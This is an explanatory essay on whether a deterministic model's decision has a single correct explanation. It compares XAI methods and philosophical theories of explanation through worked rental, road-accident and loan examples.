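# Does a deterministic model have one correct explanation? Explanation and interpretation compared

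## The question and the two answers

An explanation of a model's decision is an account of why a computer model gave a particular output for a particular input. Lenders, hospitals and courts use models fitted to past cases to score people and sort images, and a field called explainable AI, or XAI, develops methods for giving reasons for the results. Many of these models are deterministic, which means the same input always produces the same output by the same calculation. One answer is that each decision therefore has exactly one correct explanation, which a good method finds. Some writers hold instead that an explanation is an interpretation, because it always selects from the calculation, simplifies it and translates it into human terms, and that one calculation therefore allows several interpretations.

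*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) uses a refused rental application as an illustration, and this case shows where the two views differ. Suppose, with invented figures, that a letting agency's program awards 4 points per year of rental history, up to five years, and 3 points per $1,000 of monthly income, up to $10,000. Part years and part thousands count in proportion, and the program accepts anyone with at least 20 points. An applicant with no rental history who earns $6,000 a month gets 0 + 18 = 18 points, so the program refuses the application.

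The agency then runs two pieces of software that write reports on refusals. One finds the entry on which the applicant fell furthest below the maximum. The applicant was 20 points short on rental history and 12 on income, so this report gives the missing rental history as the reason. The other finds the smallest change that would have led to acceptance, measured as a share of each entry's range. Another $667 a month would have been enough, which is about 7 per cent of the income range. Half a year of rental history would also have been enough, but that is 10 per cent of its range, so this report gives low income as the reason. Both reports are accurate about the program and nobody disputes the sum, but the applicant still wants to know which report states the reason.

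The scoring program is a model, which here means a fixed procedure that turns an input into an output. In machine learning, training sets the numbers in the procedure (its parameters, or weights), which then stay fixed. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Models Explanations As Interpretations of Evidence*, describe any such model as a chain of transformation steps, each feeding the next, like the layers of a neural network or the path through a decision tree. The execution trace is the record of every intermediate value the model computed for one input. For the applicant, it fits on one line: 4 × 0 = 0, 3 × 6 = 18, 0 + 18 = 18, 18 is below 20, refuse. The trace of a large neural network is just as definite, though it can contain billions of numbers.

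The explanandum is the thing to be explained, stated exactly, together with whatever it is being contrasted with. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (2024), the philosopher Tim Räz shows how the wording of a question changes what has to be explained. He starts with the question of why a person got a certain prediction, which in principle covers the entire history of the model. The question becomes narrower if we ask why the person got a refusal rather than an acceptance, and narrower still if we ask which similar inputs would have led to an acceptance. Philosophers of science have several theories of what makes an answer to such a question explanatory, but none is generally accepted.

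An explanation is an account of why the model gave this output, and it is meant to be true of the model. Whether people without a rental history actually pay late is a question about the world, not the model. An interpretation assigns human meaning to a computation or to an explanation of it, though several of the writers below use "interpretation" differently. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. Rizzo and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, the degree to which an explanation fits the user's understanding of the model. An explanation can have either property without the other.

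Unlike the rental program, language models that companies serve over the internet can give different answers to the same prompt. They normally pick each next word with some randomness, and even with random sampling switched off, the answers can vary because rounding errors can depend on how the server groups its requests. The puzzle does not depend on this variation, because the rental program repeats itself exactly and there are still two reports.

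### The argument from determinism

The case for a single explanation has three steps:

1. The output came from one computation.
2. A true explanation of the output describes that computation.
3. Therefore rival explanations of the output cannot all be true.

Determinism supports the claim that there was one computation, but the claim does not strictly require it, since a program that makes random choices also leaves only one trace per run. Determinism also means that anyone who has the model can recover the trace by running it again, and that there is a settled fact about what the model would do with any other input.

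The dispute is over whether one execution trace implies one explanation. Two partial descriptions of the same thing can differ without contradicting each other. Explanations are incompatible only if they address the same explanandum, under the same standard, and cannot both be true. The two rental reports are compatible because one concerns lost points and the other concerns the easiest way to a different result. To reach a single explanation, the argument needs a further premise, either that only the trace counts as an explanation or that any two different explanations contradict each other. The rental reports are a counterexample to the second premise, and philosophers disagree about whether the trace is an explanation at all.

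Another gap in the argument is that a trace for one input contains less than some explanations require. The applicant's arithmetic does not show what would have happened at an income of $6,667. Finding that out requires the scoring rule or another run. An answer to "what would have changed the result?" therefore describes the model's behaviour over a range of inputs, and the computation that produced this one output is only part of that behaviour.

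Absolute uniqueness is the claim that a decision has one correct explanation, whatever the question or vocabulary. Relative uniqueness is the weaker claim that it has one correct explanation once the question, the vocabulary and the standard are fixed. The rental reports count against absolute uniqueness, unless one refuses to call them explanations, but they don't count against relative uniqueness. For example, if someone asks for the smallest rise in income that would have led to acceptance, with rental history held at zero, the only right answer is $667, to the nearest dollar.

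Relative uniqueness is not trivially true, however. A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to differ for the output to differ, and finding the smallest such change requires a measure of size. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that methods measure size differently and so return several valid answers for the same case. Even an agreed measure can produce ties. If rental history ranged up to seven and a half years instead of five, still at 4 points a year, half a year would be the same share of its range as $667 is of the income range, and the question would have two right answers with everything fixed.

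Absolute uniqueness is more often assumed than argued for. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this the assumption of explanatory unicity and finds it implicit in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the insides of neural networks. The paper connects the assumption with a human preference for coherent accounts and definite conclusions. Explanatory pluralism, an opposing view in the philosophy of science, holds that many explanations coexist without conflict because they serve different goals or simplify in different ways. This kind of pluralism is compatible with relative uniqueness, so the paper fixes both the goal and the kind of simplification before looking for conflicts.

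*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) takes a more radical pluralist position. It abandons the notion of the correct explanation and holds that what makes an explanation good depends on what the recipient already knows. It accepts that no single answer is then certain to be explanatory for everybody. That is probably right about people, but an answer does not become false when somebody fails to learn from it. Räz makes a better distinction. The asker's situation may determine which question is being asked, but if the question is about nearby inputs that would flip the decision, the answer has to draw on where the model's boundary between acceptance and refusal lies.

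### Explanations as interpretations and as statistics

Rizzo and colleagues give the most explicit statement of the view that explanations are interpretations. They split an explanation into two parts, evidence and interpretation. Evidence is any objective information that comes out of the model, such as its weights or its gradients (how fast the output changes as something inside the model changes). A computational method ξ extracts it from the model M, the input x and the output ŷ, so that e = ξ(x, ŷ, M). On their account, evidence has no inherent meaning, and an interpretation is a function g that gives it one. The result, E = g(e, x, ŷ, M), is the explanation, which answers a user's why-question.

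One of their examples is Grad-CAM, a method for image classifiers. It takes gradients at the last convolutional layer and turns them into importance weights. These weights are the evidence. The claim that they mark the parts of the picture that most influenced the classification is an interpretation, and it might be wrong. Grad-CAM's developers tested it by covering parts of the image and checking whether the output changed as the interpretation implied.

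This makes interpretation less free than the word suggests. Rizzo and colleagues treat an interpretation as a hypothesis about what certain steps of the model do, and it must be testable. They also sketch a score for the faithfulness of a whole explanation, Φ = Σ εᵢφᵢ, where φᵢ is the faithfulness of the interpretation of step i and εᵢ is the explanatory potential of the evidence, roughly how much of that step it bears on. One output can therefore have many explanations, because there are many kinds of evidence and each can be interpreted in many ways, but some explanations are better than others. Sometimes there are also several candidate explanations only because we don't know which is right. A network might tell zebras from salmon by stripes and gills or by savanna and river, and its user may be unable to find out which. These two hypotheses are incompatible, and which one is true depends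 on the network's computation, even if nobody can read it.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, reach a similar place from mathematics. A statistic, in the ordinary sense, boils a large dataset down to a few numbers. They define a statistic of a function in the same spirit, as a map

F : 𝓕(ℝᵈ) × 𝓟(ℝᵈ) × ℝᵈ → ℝᵏ

that takes a function f (the model), a probability distribution over inputs and one particular input x, and returns k numbers. Most methods for explaining single predictions after training have this form, and so do measures of fairness and of error. Nothing in the definition guarantees that the numbers explain anything.

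The rental reports are much less puzzling when compared with ordinary statistics. Five households with monthly incomes of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 18 thousand dollars have a mean income of 6 thousand and a median of 3 thousand. Neither is the one correct statistic, because they answer different questions, and each is uniquely determined once someone has chosen to compute it. If explanations are statistics of functions, fully specifying F is enough to give something close to relative uniqueness, and asking for absolute uniqueness looks like asking which average is the correct one.

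Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic "has an interpretation" when it formalizes an intuitive concept and the relation between the two is clear. Counterfactual explanations have one because they formalize the question of what would need to change for a different prediction. Feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its share in the output, do not. Bordt and colleagues consider such explanations without an interpretation common, whereas Rizzo and colleagues consider them impossible. The argument against feature attributions relies on a comparison with computability. Turing machines, the lambda calculus and general recursive functions began as separate attempts to define what a computer can compute, and they turned out to be equivalent. This convergence is a reason to think they all capture the intuitive idea. Attribution methods diverge, so they cannot all formalize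 the same notion of an important feature.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) shows four explanation methods that disagree over a single prediction of diabetes, and *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) attributes such differences to the methods' mathematical objectives rather than to noise in the measurements. This disagreement does not settle whether there is one correct explanation. There may be several notions of importance, each with its own right answer, or there may be one notion that most methods get wrong. Both papers add that there is no ground truth against which to check an explanation. A deterministic model's computation is still a matter of fact, since anyone with access can record the trace, but there is no agreed rule for getting from that trace to an explanation.

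The p-value in statistics also shows that not all readings of a correct number are equally valid. It is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true, but scientists regularly misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A correctly computed attribution can also be misread.

### Rudin's dilemma

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes a more basic objection, which applies however well people read explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes, "Explanations must be wrong." She defines an explanation as a separate, simpler model meant to reproduce most of the behaviour of a black box, a model that is too complicated to follow or kept secret by its owner. If the simpler model matched everything the black box computes, it would equal the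 black box, and nobody would need the original. Otherwise, it misrepresents the original somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the person using it may not know which kind of case they have.

An explanation can also match many of a model's outputs without correctly describing what the model computes. Rudin imagines a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Because race correlates with both in the data, a rule that predicts arrest for black people could reproduce many of the model's outputs, but it would be false as a description of the model's computation. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model containing race to COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, and concluded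 that COMPAS itself depended on race. She would call such approximations "summary statistics" or "trends". Bordt and colleagues later proposed something similar for different reasons.

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) states the objection as a theorem: no single explanation model that simplifies the underlying model can stay faithful under every distribution of inputs. The simplified model may match the original closely on average and be wrong only in a region where few inputs fall. A modest shift in the inputs toward that region then reveals the error.

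The dilemma is sound for substitutes that claim to stand in for a whole model, but not for every explanation of a single decision. "With the same rental history and $667 more a month, the program would have accepted" is much shorter than the scoring rule and still true, so an explanation can omit things without being wrong. For uniqueness, though, omission matters more than error, because the only account that omits nothing is the model together with its input. Anyone who writes a shorter account has to choose what to keep, and someone else could choose differently.

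Rudin advises using models that people can follow directly, so that the model serves as its own explanation. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) gives one measure of the predictive performance lost by doing so. Its black box reached an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an interpretable model fitted to the same outcomes. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) Predictors built from explanations of the black box performed nearly as well as the black box itself. The paper acknowledges that an unfaithful explanation could also score well, and the imagined rule about race is an example. But even if no performance were lost, an interpretable model would settle only what the model computes, not which part of the computation to call the reason. The rental program is about as interpretable as a model can be, and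 it still produced two reports.

### Other ways to draw the line

Whether the full computation counts as an explanation depends on the definition. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that it does. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast tissue density. Its classification of an image can be deduced from all the network's weights, its structure, the numbers that encode the image and the rule that selects the most probable class. They argue that this deduction is an explanation on the classic account, which treats scientific explanation as deduction from laws and particular facts. It remains an explanation however long it is, they argue, because length affects only how well people understand it, which varies from person to person.

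Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. The new explanation may approximate the old one, or it may lose nothing within a narrower range. For example, if a network outputs the absolute value |x| of its input, then f(x) = x perfectly explains its outputs for positive inputs. Under this definition, the best candidate for an absolutely unique explanation is the complete listing, from which all interpretations are derived. But Erasmus and colleagues do not claim that the listing is the only explanation. They accept pluralism and allow the same network to be explained at the level of inputs and outputs, of nodes and connections, or of the underlying electronic circuits.

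Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that the thesis that opaque models are explainable is "either trivial or false". It is trivial if an explanation is just the set of causes or states that produced the output, whether or not anyone can describe them, and false if it means that there is a true text that explains the prediction. One of his reasons is that even someone who can see every weight cannot say how the input features relate to the result, because in a nonlinear network the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. Another is that a trained network is a list of particular numbers that serves one purpose, so it lacks the generality of a law. He also says that a trained model does not behave stochastically, so his objection does not depend on randomness.

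The point about laws counts against only one theory of explanation. The point about features is stronger, because it shows that a complete and true record can fail to answer the question someone asked. Räz partly agrees, arguing that the entire history of an output is not an explanation because nobody can grasp it. If that is right, the trace cannot be the unique explanation, and only selective accounts remain as candidates. Páez himself would give up the search for a single notion of explanation and ask whether people can use a system successfully, for instance by working out what would happen if something were different. There may be several ways to achieve this, and in his view it hardly matters which of them we call explanations.

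Broniatowski, writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that an explanation describes how an output came about, while an interpretation relates the output to what the system is for and to the user's goals. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should see a mechanic. In his rental example, a statistical formula scores the applicant. The explanation is that the formula gave a result below the threshold when applied to the applicant's data, and the interpretation is that the applicant has no rental history and should build one.

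On these definitions, explanation is nearly unique, and most of the variety is in interpretation, since users have different goals. But the two overlap. Broniatowski remarks that the explanation need not single out rental history, though an analyst who looked at the formula might notice that it contributed most. That observation describes the mechanism, but it also selects one part of it. American credit law requires both description and selection. Regulation B, which he quotes, obliges a creditor to disclose the "principal reasons" for a refusal and to "accurately describe the factors actually considered". The computation determines which factors were considered, but somebody has to decide what makes a reason principal.

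### One model or many

This plurality is often confused with another kind, in which several models predict equally well but rely on different features, so each has its own explanation for the same case. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film about witnesses who give conflicting accounts of one event. Earlier work on disagreement compared explanation methods on a fixed model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) instead applies a fixed method to different models, and it calls the two questions orthogonal. Only the question about a fixed model bears on the argument from determinism, because that argument does not cover how a different model might have reached the same decision.

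Another of Páez's arguments shifts from one to the other. He notes that training data often cannot single out one setting of a network's parameters, because many settings predict equally well. He infers that nobody can verify which model produced an output, and hence that nobody can give a true account of it. This holds for someone who has only the data, but not for someone who has the saved weights, because those weights are the model that produced the output, even if the data would have allowed others.

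The engineer Manish Narwaria comes as close as anyone to demanding uniqueness outright. His example in *Does Explainable Machine Learning Uncover the Black Box in Vision Applications?* (2021) combines both kinds of plurality. He gave two photographs of zebras to two image classifiers, which recognized the animal in both with a probability above 0.9. He then used LIME, a method that marks the image regions that matter most to a prediction. For one classifier, LIME marked the legs in the first photograph and the middle of the body in the second. For the other, it marked the legs and face in the first photograph and the face and body in the second. Narwaria regards the differences among the four maps as a defect and hopes for a signature of each object that stays the same across images.

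Each of the four maps explains a different decision, so they are not competing explanations of the same one. The two photographs are separate inputs with separate traces, and a classifier may properly use the legs where they are clearly visible. The two classifiers are also different models. Narwaria counts the possible explanations of an object as m × n × p, for m images, n models and p explanation methods. For one decision by one model, m and n are both 1, which leaves p possible explanations, one for each method.

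## A fatal road accident: one chain of causes, several explanations

One event can have several explanations even when no software produces them. In 1958, the philosopher N. R. Hanson imagined how different people would explain the same road death. A physician would give multiple haemorrhage as the cause, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a defect in the brakeblock, and a town planner the tall shrubbery at the turning. Hanson concluded that an event has as many causes as it has explanations. Bas van Fraassen used the example in *The Scientific Image* (1980) in presenting his theory that every explanation answers a particular question.

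Hanson gave no figures, but invented ones let us check his four experts. A car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a turning, and a cart is standing across the road just beyond it. Shrubbery hides the cart until the car is 30 metres away. The driver brakes at once, but the defective brakes slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second. A car that starts at speed v and slows at a steady rate a stops in v²/2a metres, here 400/8 = 50 metres. The car is still moving at about 13 metres per second when it hits the cart, and a passenger bleeds to death. Suppose nothing here happens by chance, so the speed, the brakes and the view determine the collision, and the collision determines the injuries.

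| Change | Distance needed to stop | Distance at which the cart comes into view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 m | 30 m | Collision |
| Sound brakes, which slow the car twice as fast | 25 m | 30 m | No collision |
| Approach at 15 metres per second | 28 m | 30 m | No collision |
| No shrubbery | 50 m | 60 m | No collision |

Any one of these changes would have prevented the collision, so the carriage-builder, the barrister and the planner each identified a cause of it. The physician correctly explains a later stage of the same chain, so all four explanations are correct even though the chain is deterministic.

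The experts' claims do not conflict, although van Fraassen says that in a certain sense their answers cannot be combined. The planner holds the state of the car fixed and claims that, even with those brakes, the accident need not have happened. The mechanic holds the road fixed and claims that better brakes would have been enough. Each varies what the other holds fixed, so nobody can make both suppositions at once. But both claims are true, because either sound brakes or a clear view would have prevented the collision. The experts would contradict each other only if each added that nothing else would have helped.

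Another of van Fraassen's examples supports this milder reading. One person, thinking of a fuse that leads to a barrel of gunpowder, says that if Tom lit the fuse, there would be an explosion. Another, knowing that Tom is cautious and would disconnect the fuse first, says that if Tom lit it, there would be no explosion. Van Fraassen suggests that they are not contradicting each other, because what each sentence means depends on what the speaker holds fixed. Once the speakers specify this, both sentences can be true.

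Van Fraassen lists four rules that philosophers have proposed for picking out the real cause from all the contributing factors. Lewis White Beck chose the factor over which we have most control, while Ernest Nagel thought it was often a factor outside our control. Richard Braithwaite chose the unknown factors and David Bohm the most variable ones. From the driver's point of view, Beck's rule picks out the speed of the car, and Nagel's could pick out the shrubbery. More facts about the collision would not help anyone choose between these rules.

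### The three parts of a why-question

On van Fraassen's theory, a why-question has three parts, which he writes as

Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩.

Pₖ is the topic, the fact that the questioner wants explained. X is the contrast class, the set of alternatives, including Pₖ. R is the relevance relation, which specifies the kind of reason the questioner wants, such as a preceding event, a motive or a function. A direct answer has the form "Pₖ, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It is true if Pₖ and A are true, the other members of X are false, and A stands in the relation R to Pₖ and X. The word "because" expresses only the last of these conditions. Speakers seldom state all three parts of the question, so the same words can express different questions.

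The best answer depends on the topic. If the topic is that the car hit the cart, the defective brakes are a good answer. If it is that the injured passenger died rather than recovered, the bleeding is a better answer, because the state of the brakes does not show why these injuries were fatal.

The contrast class can change the answer even when the topic stays the same. Suppose the question is why the car hit the cart at 13 metres per second. If the alternative is that it stopped in time, the answer is that the brakes were defective. If the alternative is that it hit the cart at the full 20 metres per second, the answer is that the driver braked and the brakes partly worked.

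Changing the contrast sometimes leaves a question with no answer. Van Fraassen's example is paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop, and only a few of them. A mother asks why her eldest son has it when his brothers do not, and the doctor can answer that he had untreated syphilis. Now suppose that every member of the son's country club has had untreated syphilis, and someone asks why he, of all the members, has paresis. Syphilis no longer distinguishes him from the others, and no other known medical factor does.

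Van Fraassen illustrates the relevance relation with the question of why blood circulates through the body. One answer is that the heart pumps it, and another is that the tissues need oxygen. Both are true, but someone who wants to know the mechanism needs the first.

The relevance relation also gives explanations a direction that the arithmetic lacks. Anyone who knows the angle of the sun can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow. Normally, only the height explains the shadow. Similarly, an investigator might work out a car's speed from its skid marks, but the marks do not explain the speed. Van Fraassen thinks a change of interest can reverse the direction. In a story he wrote to show this, a man builds a tower high enough for its shadow to cover a certain terrace at every sunset. The shadow then helps to explain the height, because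 the question is about what the builder wanted.

These three parts determine which statements count as answers, but not which answer is best. Van Fraassen compares answers by how likely they are to be true, by how strongly they favour the topic over its alternatives, and by whether another answer makes them irrelevant. At one university, for example, women had a lower admission rate than men because they tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into. If the university turns a woman down, the department she applied to is a better answer than her sex, because her sex adds nothing once we know the department. Van Fraassen has no formula for weighing these standards, and he is less confident in this part of his theory than in the rest.

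He also points out that the same question about a deterministic process can have several equally good answers. The car was doing about 18 metres per second when it was 20 metres from the cart, and about 15.5 when it was 10 metres away. Because the process is deterministic, either speed, given the brakes, fixes the speed at impact, so either can explain it.

### One history behind many reports

Someone who believes in a single explanation can accept all this and say that the experts were reporting parts of it. Peter Railton developed this idea in 1981, and *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson 1993) sets out his account. Railton proposed that an ideal explanatory text lies behind the short explanations people give. This text is a complete and rigorous account of everything relevant to the event, including the laws. A statement carries explanatory information to the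 extent that it would help someone who did not know the text to answer questions about the text's contents.

On this account, "the brakes were defective" gives the listener information about how quickly the car slowed, and "the shrubbery was tall" gives information about the driver's view. Both statements are information about the same text, but some statements reveal more of it than others, so explanations differ in degree. Railton admitted that nobody had a satisfactory account of this kind of information.

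David Lewis defended a related view in "Causal Explanation" (1986). He held that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. An event has one full history, and each explanation gives part of it.

Determinism makes this picture more attractive. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Wesley Salmon distinguishes three ideas of what an explanation does: it shows that the event had to happen, shows that the event was to be expected, or fits the event into patterns that exist in the world. An explanation of a chance event can do the third without the first two, since the decay of an atom can be improbable and still obey statistical laws. In a deterministic world the three seem to go together, and the calculation that the car needed 50 metres does them all. Philosophers who disagree about explanation in general can then agree about what a complete account of the accident would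 achieve.

Van Fraassen denies that the complete account would be an explanation. He argues that a being who knew everything could answer any why-question but, without particular interests, would never ask one, and so would have no explanations in our sense. On his view, information is an explanation only in relation to a question, just as a person is a neighbour only in relation to someone else. The dispute is partly about the word "explanation". A defender of Railton could stop calling the complete account an explanation and still claim that all correct explanations of an event draw on one body of fact. That claim seems right about the accident, but it is weaker than absolute uniqueness, because many explanations can draw on the same facts.

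Van Fraassen also questions whether the causal history is fully objective. On an earlier account that he attributes to Lewis, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose an alarm clock wakes a man at seven. On this account, his going to sleep the night before is also a cause, because he would not have woken at seven without it. One can reply that both events belong to the history and that "because" picks out whichever matters in the conversation. Van Fraassen accepts this but adds that what would have happened depends on what the speaker holds fixed, as it did with Tom's fuse. Context therefore has some influence on what the history contains.

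This objection is weaker when people can state exactly what they are holding fixed. In the invented accident, we make only the named change and calculate the stopping distance from the formula. Similarly, we can rerun a deterministic model with one input changed and everything else held fixed.

Vocabulary is a harder problem for absolute uniqueness. Lloyd and Anderson argue that the ideal text cannot avoid theories entirely, so it needs a theoretical language. Railton suggested that different sciences fill in different portions of the same text. For the accident, medicine would fill in the portion about blood vessels, and mechanics would fill in the portion about braking. But even if the accident is deterministic, these portions may not fit together in one vocabulary, and more than one vocabulary might work. One could imagine a final theory that provides the right vocabulary, but this is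 a further assumption about science.

### Limits on relevance

Van Fraassen's theory seems to let a questioner choose any relevance relation R, an objection Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised in 1987. According to Lloyd and Anderson, they argued that without restrictions on R, for any two true statements there is a context in which the first is the only explanation of the second. Suppose the car was green, and define R so that only the statement "the car was green" bears it to the collision and its alternatives. Then the only answer to why the car hit the cart is that the car was green.

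Kitcher and Salmon's own example was the question of why President Kennedy died on 22 November 1963. The contrast class contains his death on other days of that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets then counts as an answer. Kitcher and Salmon thought we should reject the question, because twentieth-century science did not recognise astral influence as a form of relevance.

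The objection also matters for relative uniqueness. The rigged question about the green car has one correct answer only because somebody built the answer into the question. A similar worry about computation is that, without limits on which physical states may stand for which computational ones, any physical system implements any computation. Relative uniqueness is therefore interesting only if we have reasons for choosing the question and the standard that do not depend on the answer they produce.

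Van Fraassen did state a limit: only scientifically relevant factors can be relevant to an explanation, and context determines which of them are. Lloyd and Anderson, following Alan Richardson, think that Kitcher and Salmon overlooked the effect of this limit, and Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also argues that the charge misunderstands the role of context. Kitcher and Salmon proposed that the genuine relevance relations may depend on the branch of science and its stage of development. In practice this limit is close to van Fraassen's, and both exclude astrology and the colour of the car.

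The remaining dispute is about the nature of such limits. In *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (reprinted 1997), Salmon and Kitcher present van Fraassen with a dilemma. Either he sets no constraints and anything can count as an explanation, or he sets some and has to admit that explanation has an objective side that context does not supply. Lloyd and Anderson reply that people can find out which relations are objective only through the theories they accept. They imagine a study in which one member of a group develops lung cancer. Jane holds a biomedical theory on which smoking is relevant, so when asked why, she can answer that this person smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick cannot reject the question because a tarot reader told him that smoking is irrelevant, but he could reject it if he justifiably held a scientific theory on which smoking is irrelevant.

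This is a good description of how people give and assess explanations, though a theory that Dick justifiably holds may still be false. It also shows that the limits leave much undecided in Hanson's example. We can exclude the colour of the car on scientific grounds, but the brakes and the shrubbery are both relevant, and science gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

### Partial answers and incompatible ones

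Some of this dependence on context disappears when people state their questions in full. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, an explanation may seem to depend on context only because people have left a relevant feature unstated, such as the contrast class. The carriage-builder's full question is why the car failed to stop within 30 metres, given its speed. The planner's full question is why the cart came into view only at 30 metres, when the car needed 50 to stop. Each question has a definite answer, and the two answers are compatible.

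The experts could also be giving parts of the answer to a single question. If someone asks which of the three changes would have prevented the collision, the complete answer lists all three, and an expert who mentions only one gives part of it. The car's speeds at 20 and 10 metres from the cart are also parts of one record of its motion. Someone who needs only one item will accept any of several replies, but there is still only one complete list. Compatible partial answers, like the two rental reports, therefore do not refute relative uniqueness.

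Two engineers might give incompatible answers about whether the brake defect explains why the car did not stop in time. One says that sound brakes would have slowed the car by 8 metres per second every second, so it would have stopped in 25 metres. The other says 6, so the car would have needed 33 metres and hit the cart anyway. They cannot both be right, but a test of sound brakes would show who is wrong, so their disagreement does not refute relative uniqueness. A counterexample would need two incompatible answers that both meet every requirement of the agreed standard.

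## A refused loan: several sufficient reasons, one complete reason

A loan rule with three yes-or-no conditions is small enough that we can list every answer to a fully stated question. Suppose a lender's program approves an application if the applicant has both an adequate income and long employment, or has a guarantor, who promises to repay the loan if the borrower does not. With I for adequate income, E for long employment and G for a guarantor, the rule is

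approve = (I ∧ E) ∨ G,

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The symbol ¬ means "not", so ¬I stands for a low income. An applicant has a low income, short employment and no guarantor, and the program refuses the loan.

### Reasons for refusal and routes to approval

One way to explain the refusal is to look for facts about the applicant that guarantee it. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, define an abductive explanation as a minimal set of an input's feature values that guarantees the model's output, whatever values the other features take. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call the same thing a sufficient reason. A set is minimal if the guarantee fails as soon as we drop any member. We can test every combination of the applicant's three facts:

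| Facts we hold fixed | Could the program still approve? |
|---|---|
| Low income | Yes, with a guarantor |
| Short employment | Yes, with a guarantor |
| No guarantor | Yes, with adequate income and long employment |
| Low income, short employment | Yes, with a guarantor |
| Low income, no guarantor | No |
| Short employment, no guarantor | No |
| All three | No, but one fact is superfluous |

A low income with no guarantor is therefore one sufficient reason for the refusal, and short employment with no guarantor is another. These are different answers to the same question, but they are compatible because each guarantees a refusal.

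We can also explain the refusal by asking what would have led to approval. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the output if their values changed and all the others stayed the same. A guarantor would have been enough. A better income and longer employment would also have been enough together, but neither would have been enough alone. These are the two minimal changes, and they can differ in size because "minimal" means only that no part of the change is unnecessary.

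Each minimal change shares at least one feature with each sufficient reason:

| | Low income, no guarantor | Short employment, no guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Find a guarantor | Guarantor | Guarantor |
| Better income and longer employment | Income | Employment |

Ignatiev and colleagues proved that this always happens. A hitting set for a list of sets shares at least one member with each of them. They showed that the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa, a result they derive from Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. If a change leaves every fact in some sufficient reason as it was, that reason still guarantees a refusal, so the change fails. Conversely, if a set of facts includes none of the facts that some successful change alters, the applicant could make that change while the whole set stayed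 true, so the set does not guarantee a refusal.

Anyone who has the full list of sufficient reasons can therefore work out the full list of minimal changes. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a feature appears in one list if and only if it appears in the other, which gives a useful way to check methods against each other. One method might give "low income and no guarantor" and another "find a guarantor", and both could be right. But if two methods each gave a supposedly full list and the lists involved different features, at least one list would be wrong.

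The theorem reveals an error in a worked example by Ignatiev and colleagues. Their decision tree, a model that tests features of the input one after another, predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. It predicts "skip" for long texts. For short ones it predicts "read" if the thread is new, and otherwise only if the author is known. For a short text in a new thread by a known author, they give "short, new thread" as the only sufficient reason. But "short, known author" is also sufficient, because the tree predicts "read" for a short text by a known author whether or not the thread is new. If the first reason were the only one, changing the thread alone would change the prediction, and it does not. The mistake is easy to make because the tree tests only length and thread for this text, so someone who follows the computation never reaches the test for the author.

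An explanation that follows the computation can also include features that the prediction does not need. *No silver bullet* (2023) shows that this often happens with paths through decision trees. Suppose the lender's program asks about income, then employment, then a guarantor. An applicant with an adequate income, short employment and a guarantor goes through all three questions, though having a guarantor is enough for approval. *No silver bullet* (2023) therefore argues that even models simple enough to read need software to explain them. This qualifies Rudin's advice, because people can read such a model correctly and still miss its minimal reasons.

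### One formula that contains all the reasons

Darwiche and Hirth define the complete reason for a decision as all its sufficient reasons joined by "or". For the refused applicant this is

(¬I ∧ ¬G) ∨ (¬E ∧ ¬G), or equivalently (¬I ∨ ¬E) ∧ ¬G.

In words, the complete reason is that the applicant had no guarantor and had a low income or short employment. Darwiche and Hirth point out that it is unique up to logical equivalence. People can write it differently, but every version is true in the same cases.

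The first arrangement lists the sufficient reasons. The second lists the minimal changes, because making either half of it false would reverse the refusal. A guarantor makes ¬G false, while a better income and longer employment together make (¬I ∨ ¬E) false. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) shows that this holds in general, so one formula contains both kinds of explanation.

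This applicant fails every condition, so the complete reason is the rule for refusing anyone. For a second applicant, with an adequate income but short employment and no guarantor, the complete reason is only ¬E ∧ ¬G. Darwiche and Hirth reserve "because" for decisions with a single sufficient reason. They would say that the program refused the second applicant *because* of short employment and no guarantor, but would make no such statement about the first. Most people use the word more loosely and would accept "because your income is low and you have no guarantor" for the first applicant.

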